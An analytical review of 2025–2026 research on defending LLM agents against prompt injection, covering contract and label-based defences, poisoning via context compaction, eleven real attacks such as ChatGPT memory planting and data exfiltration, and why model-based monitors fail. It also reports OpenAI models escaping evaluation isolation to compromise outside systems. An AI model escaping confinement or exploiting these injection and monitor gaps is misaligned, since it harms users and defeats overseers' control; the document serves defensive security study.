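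With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both the agent and the defender, APEX stopped every attack on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56 per cent of attacks succeeded on the sixth. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 86.60 per cent of tasks when not under attack, close to the 88.66 per cent it completed with no defence. APEX also stopped every adaptive attack in tests on parts of three benchmarks. Each of its checks helped in some settings. On a benchmark where attackers add their own tools, removing the contract check raised the attack success rate from zero to 57.60 per cent, while removing the decoys had no effect. Removing the decoys did raise the rate on another benchmark, from zero to 6.45 per cent.

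These results are much better than FIDES's, although with a newer model. But the contract can't fully express a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email", because the email determines the actions. APEX would need explicit limits on what the email may authorise, and the user's approval to change them. APEX also doesn't cover harm that stays within the contract. Its own example is an attacker who controls only the content of a reply based on an email thread, which is the kind of reply the mail assistant's owner asked for.

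### Whether the endorsing model is back inside the boundary

A model that decides what to endorse becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a wrong decision can let hostile data control a privileged action. The danger depends on what the model reads before it decides and how much its decision can affect.

The model that writes an APEX contract reads only trusted material, so it may misunderstand the owner, but a stranger can't cause the misunderstanding. During the task, a model may still have to judge which value fits a vague description, and hostile text could affect that judgement. APEX's code limits the damage by offering the model only candidates from sources the contract permits. The separate model in FIDES reads hostile text, but when it is restricted to answering yes or no, a successful attack can only change that answer.

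ATrust has neither safeguard. Its small model reads the attacker's text and can pass a condensed version straight to the planner. This puts a model back inside the boundary, in much the same position as Copilot's classifier. Relevance may be easier to judge than hostility, and the results so far are good, but an attacker can keep looking for text the model accepts.

### When a summary removes the labels

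Labels and contracts both require the application to track who wrote what, and long sessions can destroy that information. When a conversation approaches the model's input limit, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier part and the agent continues from the summary. The summary may combine the user's words with text from documents and attackers.

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the application inserted the summary as a message from the user. They studied the effect on Progent, a defence that derives the agent's permissions from the user's request. They had Progent write a new policy for each request, because the agent finished 68 per cent of later tasks that way, but only 12 per cent with a policy fixed at the start.

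In one test, the user had stated which account to pay rent to, and an attacker's notice gave a different account as ordinary data. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 per cent with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. The leading models that wrote the summaries usually flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged false data.

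A better summary can't completely solve this. Fei and colleagues consider any defence that reads text with no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. They prove that

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the defence reads in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the attacker's record has the same format and distribution of values as a genuine one, and nothing else in the text differs, TV is zero. The defence then accepts forged and genuine values at the same rate. The same limit should apply to ATrust when a real bill and a forged one arrive through the same tool.

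Their remedy is to give the defence the user's own messages, word for word, while the agent still reads the summary. The application attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives. If a message is later missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 AgentDojo runs with attacks, no attacker's action went through.

FIDES would need a similar separation. It could safely give a summary the combined label of everything that went into it, but the owner's request would then be labelled untrusted along with the stranger's email. Anything the agent saves must also keep its label. If the assistant copies a line from the stranger's email into its notes on Monday and the label is lost, it will treat that line as trusted when it reads the notes on Tuesday.

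## A proposal to treat every model as untrusted, tested on eleven attacks

CaMeL and FIDES both trust one model, the planner, on the grounds that no untrusted text reaches it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which no model belongs in the trusted computing base, whatever it has read, and the system around the model must enforce the security guarantees. It is a position paper that argues for a direction of research and doesn't present a working system. The team, from Google, Meta, the testing company Gray Swan and several universities, released it in May 2026 and has revised it since.

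### What designers still have to trust

The paper compares the model to an ordinary program running on an operating system. The program may request anything, but a reference monitor approves or refuses each request. The monitor's decision doesn't depend on why the model made the request, so a tool call would get the same answer whether it resulted from a stranger's email, a misread instruction or an aim of the model's own. Christodorescu and colleagues limit their claim to outside attackers and leave hallucination and deception by models to the field of AI safety. *Kairos* assumes more broadly that the agent may be "fully adversarial" and may try to mislead the monitor.

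Calling the model untrusted moves the trust elsewhere. The designer now depends on:

- the hardware, the operating system and the software that isolates the agent;
- the monitor, and the code that routes every request through it;
- the policy, and therefore whoever or whatever wrote it;
- the records that the policy consults, such as who sent a message or who may read a file.

In a real system, the list of trusted components gets long. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents that work in a terminal, and assumes that an attacker can make the model produce any command. It still has to trust the operating system's kernel, the system-call tracing layer, a temporary file system, a network proxy and the code that works out what each command does. It also has to trust Lean, the proof checker used to verify the engine. *Kairos* trusts the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine.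 It also treats the connection to the model's provider as internal and assumes that the provider doesn't collude with the attacker, so it trusts the company running the model even though it doesn't trust the model.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises products that run the policy engine in the same process as the agent, including a governance toolkit from Microsoft. An agent that gained control of that process could alter the policy engine, which would violate Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof. *AgentKernel*'s design relies on two trusted parts: a local kernel that all the agent's inputs, memories and actions must pass through, and a remote registry that issues credentials.

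None of this meets Anderson's standard of being small enough to test completely. But engineers can read the code and repair a particular flaw in it, which they can't yet do with a model's weights.

### Eleven attacks, sorted by principle

Christodorescu and colleagues support their position with eleven attacks on real products, and ask which established security principle each attack violated. Two of the five principles are least privilege and complete mediation. A third, tamper resistance, means an attacker can't change the trusted computing base. A fourth, secure information flow, means data moves only where the policy allows. The last, "human weak link", means a design must account for people who misread a permission request, misconfigure a policy or write a bug.

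The paper's table marks information flow for every attack. The right-hand column below gives the other principles it marks.

| Target | What the controls allowed | Also marked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made the assistant search private data and hide it in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent (exposed files) | A testing tool opened the agent's files to the internet | Least privilege |
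| ChatGPT's memory | Text from a web page became a lasting instruction | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | The agent could edit its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chat service | The chat page ran code contained in the model's answer | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools built on models | The terminal obeyed control codes in a model's output | Complete mediation |
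| Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent | Personal details went from a logged-in site to an attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Devin (leaked secrets) | The agent could send stored keys to any server | Least privilege |
| Cursor, a coding assistant | A support ticket led the agent to keys outside the project | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | A command exempt from approval could carry data out | Least privilege |
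| Computer-use agents | A web page got an agent to run a command | Least privilege, human weak link |

According to this table, information flow failed in eleven cases, least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link in two each. The paper's descriptions differ from the table in three cases. The text adds least privilege for ChatGPT's memory, adds complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor, and omits the human weak link for Operator, leaving only information flow. Counting by the text gives seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation, three for tamper resistance and one for the human weak link. The Cursor and Operator mismatches were already in the earlier version of the analysis, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025). The ChatGPT mismatch arose because the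 revision changed the text but not the table.

The score of eleven out of eleven for information flow is less striking than it looks. The paper defines the principle mainly as a ban on leaking secrets, but the Amp attack ran commands and didn't require any secret to leave the machine. The paper also counts accepting instructions from an unknown source as a violation. On that reading, every indirect prompt injection violates information flow by definition, so all eleven attacks were bound to count.

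The authors also chose the sample themselves. For ten of the eleven attacks, they cite the blog of Johann Rehberger, one of the authors. Rehberger's findings are solid, but the blog reflects what one researcher likes to look for. All eleven attacks end in leaked data or in commands and actions that the attacker chose. None ends in a false summary or a misleading reply within the agent's permissions, the kind of harm a monitor is least able to stop. The sample therefore can't show what fraction of attacks these principles would prevent. No one rebuilt the products with the missing controls and repeated the attacks, which would have tested the controls and shown how much useful work they blocked.

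It does show that products from several leading companies shipped without protections that security engineers have recommended for decades. One could object that a critic with five broad principles will always find one that fits. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Ring-0 by Default* because they started from a list that was not drawn up with agents in mind. They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for each one's counterpart in deployed agents. Only 11 had carried over with their protection intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections.

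They then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, covering 25 mechanisms that the documentation couldn't settle. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms, made the description more precise for 7, and changed the verdict from missing to partly present for 2. They found, for example, that access checks belonged to individual tools, so the shell would carry out a file change that the file tool had refused. The experiments tested whether a boundary held and didn't measure how often attackers get through. A textbook list also includes mechanisms that a particular agent may not need.

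### How ChatGPT's memory failed

ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. In 2024 Rehberger found that a web page or document could make ChatGPT save an attacker's instruction as one of these facts. The macOS app then sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server, in that conversation and every later one. The app sent the data through automatic image requests, as in EchoLeak.

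Christodorescu and colleagues find three violations. The system treated its memory as a trusted record of the user's preferences, but a third party could write to it. The app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't call for it. And information from a trusted store flowed to an untrusted server.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger's original report, points to a fourth violation that the paper doesn't mention. OpenAI introduced a check on outgoing addresses in December 2023 but relied on each app to apply it. The web version did, but the iOS app didn't, and neither did the macOS and Android apps released the following year. This is a failure of complete mediation, because some paths bypassed the check. New apps couldn't have skipped it if OpenAI had enforced it on its own servers.

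Rehberger had reported in May 2024 that outsiders could plant memories. OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue, not a security one. In June he sent a demonstration of the whole attack, and in September OpenAI fixed the macOS app. The fix stopped data from leaving, but a web page could still plant a memory, and Rehberger advised users to review what ChatGPT had saved about them. OpenAI's first decision illustrates the paper's complaint. A company that blames the model's obedience will try to improve the model, and may never ask why nothing checked the write to memory.

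Such a check is awkward to design. The 2025 report suggests cleaning the text before storing it, or asking the user to confirm each memory. Labels like those in FIDES would also have contained the attack, since a memory taken from a web page would stay untrusted. But if a user asked ChatGPT to remember her flight times from an airline's email, every later conversation that loaded that memory would start out untrusted, and the assistant would lose privileges in all of them until she endorsed the memory.

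### When the policy depends on the task

An Android app can declare its permissions at installation because its developer wrote it for a fixed purpose, but an agent has no fixed purpose until somebody gives it a task. The 2025 report gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to leave a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may not access anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session, a policy nobody could have written before she made the request.

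She then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs the comment box, so the policy should permit less. But the agent has now read the issue, which may contain text from strangers. Clearing its context and deriving a new policy would be safe, although the agent would forget what it had learned. If it keeps the context, the issue's text must not influence the new policy.

Suppose the issue also states that it depends on another one. A helpful agent would read both before writing the summary, but the narrow policy would stop it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that prompt injection exploits this same ability to adjust a task to instructions found along the way. They distinguish helpful adjustments from attacks by where the instruction came from and how much it changes the task. An administrator could let the agent read any issue in the project but write only to the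 one the user named. That would probably suit most people, but it would be too loose for a project with confidential issues.

Web browsers face a similar problem, since almost every page loads code from elsewhere while it runs. The problem is manageable because each script comes from a known address, the site's owner chooses which addresses to allow, and the browser confines what a script can reach. The source of an agent's instructions is much harder to establish. The closest thing to confinement inside the model is its training to rank instructions by source, which makes it likely to follow that ranking but doesn't guarantee it.

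### From a rule in words to an action a program can check

A monitor needs a formal policy, but users, companies and legislators write their rules in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues want software that translates one into the other, and they propose a test for whether a translation is right. Let N(s, a) be 1 if the rule in words permits action a in state s, and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(s, a) be the same for the formal policy. The translation is correct if

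N(s, a) = P(s, a)

for every action and every state that the system can reach. Where P permits something that N forbids, an attacker may be able to use the gap. Where P forbids something that N permits, the agent fails at honest work.

No program can compute N directly, because natural language is ambiguous. The paper divides the problem into three parts. The first is to fix what the words refer to, such as which sites count as "trusted". The second is to restrict the form of the rules, or of the policies, until they can be compared reliably. The third is to build a translator with a measurable limit on how far its output departs from the original, and to maintain that limit as the task develops. The paper concedes that any automatic comparison would be probabilistic, so the policy could be wrong even if the monitor enforced it perfectly.

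A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is hard to enforce on a browser agent because the agent produces clicks and keystrokes, which are as hard to write rules for as they were for CaMeL. The 2025 report describes ceLLMate, which instead checks the resulting web requests, with help from the site's developers, who know what each request does. A program can then recognise an attempt to add a comment to issue 745, but it can't tell whether the comment is sensitive. "We're done" reveals nothing sensitive in most projects, but it might if the issue concerned an unannounced product.

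The Claude Code attack came from the same gap. Anthropic wanted to keep private data on the developer's machine, and expressed this as a list of commands that needed the user's approval. The list left out a routine diagnostic command that could also send data off the machine. Each command was easy to check, but the list didn't accurately capture the aim.

### A second model as the monitor

Letting a second language model judge what the first one proposes puts a model back into the trusted computing base and makes the base probabilistic, even though a model can make a reasonable guess at whether a comment is sensitive. The 2025 report compares this to the processor feature that prevents data from being run as code, which would be of little use if it worked only 99 per cent of the time.

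Encryption can fail by chance, because a thief might guess the key, but cryptographers can calculate how unlikely that is under stated assumptions. Nobody has a comparable bound on how likely a model is to fail when an attacker can choose its input. One of the paper's ideas for label creep, estimating how much each input influenced an output, has the same weakness, because an attacker could look for text whose influence the estimate misses.

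A second model may also fail on the same inputs as the first. Suppose an attack has a 5 per cent chance of fooling the agent and the same chance of fooling the monitor. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 0.25 per cent of attempts. If the same texts fool both models, the figure stays at 5 per cent and the monitor adds nothing. Christodorescu and colleagues expect failures to be correlated because the models have learned from similar data. *Ring-0 by Default* describes a more direct problem. A model-based permission monitor in its experiments received text that the agent controlled, so an agent under an attacker's influence could address the monitor.

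Such monitors are still useful. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they catch many failures that training or human approval misses. A model-based monitor is safest when it can only refuse. If ordinary code already limits what the agent may do, a monitor that fails is no worse than having no monitor. That stops being true once a company loosens those limits because it relies on the monitor.

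### Would a robust model be enough?

Some researchers think developers should focus on making the model itself more resistant. If a model almost never obeyed instructions in untrusted text, developers wouldn't have to redesign their software or accept slower agents that finish fewer tasks. This objection has become stronger since 2025. The position paper's claim that attackers keep succeeding without much more effort fits the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke better than it fits the leading models of 2026.

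Christodorescu and colleagues reply first that nobody can define perfect robustness, because the model would have to judge what the user intended and how harmful an instruction might be. That is true, but their own proposal has the same problem, since whoever derives the policy must also interpret the user's intention. The advantage of a policy is that a program can derive it from trusted text alone and then apply it without reinterpreting it each time new untrusted text arrives.

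They also reply that models are unpredictable, and that small changes in the input can produce very different behaviour even with the randomness setting at zero. The randomness matters less than they suggest. A perfectly repeatable model with an undiscovered weakness would be easier to attack, because an attack that worked in testing would also work on the victim.

A better reply is that failures can become more harmful even as they become rarer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Training has lowered the likelihood, but the possible harm keeps growing as agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. If training cuts the chance of a failure to a tenth while new permissions make each failure twenty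 times as harmful, the expected harm doubles. Anthropic still concludes that the benefits favour deployment, provided its products can be made safe. Controls outside the model are the part of that effort that directly limits the harm.

### Would a capable model break out anyway?

The opposite objection is that no confinement will hold a sufficiently capable model. An attacker who steers an agent can also use its skills, which by 2026 included finding security flaws. *Tether* excludes kernel attacks and sandbox escapes from its scope, as sandbox research usually does. *Kairos* assumes that its monitor covers every channel. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models under evaluation in July 2026 got past their isolation through a shared internal service and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

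According to the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, text that takes over one agent can spread to another in a separate sandbox if they share email, chat or documents. A designer therefore has to count any service that several agents can reach as something the system trusts, even if it seems like basic infrastructure.

This objection weakens the guarantee but gives no reason to trust the model, since a model able to defeat a well-built sandbox would be more dangerous without one. Christodorescu and colleagues favour several barriers that work in different ways, such as a sandbox, a separation of instructions from data and a tracker of information flow, so that no single weakness defeats them all. The barriers are independent in practice only if they don't all rely on the same kernel or shared service. Even then, a guarantee about a confined agent holds only as long as the confinement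 does, and designers should expect to revise it as models get better at finding flaws.

### Who has to act

Different organisations often supply the model, the software around it and the credentials, so none of them can build the whole boundary alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of leading models, divides the work in its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Developers train models to resist injection and anticipate how others will use them. Deployers, who offer agents to users, are responsible for sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and logs. Tool and harness providers supply the connectors and the software that runs the model's loop of tool calls. The brief also assigns responsibilities to outside services that agents deal with, such as shops, and to users, who decide what an agent may access.

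The brief sensibly recommends that guidance for each group cover only the layers that group controls, but it describes the providers' role in a single sentence about supplying components. It also calls the harness a natural point for enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it, which makes the provider the obvious party to build the reference monitor. A provider could, for example, apply one access rule to the whole agent, so that an action blocked in the file tool is also blocked in the shell.

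GitLost shows why the brief's division of responsibility needs more detail. The brief assigns least privilege to the organisation that ran the workflow, but GitHub, which provided the harness, was much better placed to make narrow access the default. With ChatGPT's memory there was no such division, because OpenAI had built the model, the memory and the apps, and only OpenAI could add the missing checks.

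Users have the least control. The owner of a mail assistant can decline to connect her bank account but can't make the sending tool check whose message prompted a reply. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions users grant, and suggests granting some permissions only for a single task and revoking them afterwards. It admits that this works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar daily from incoming mail.
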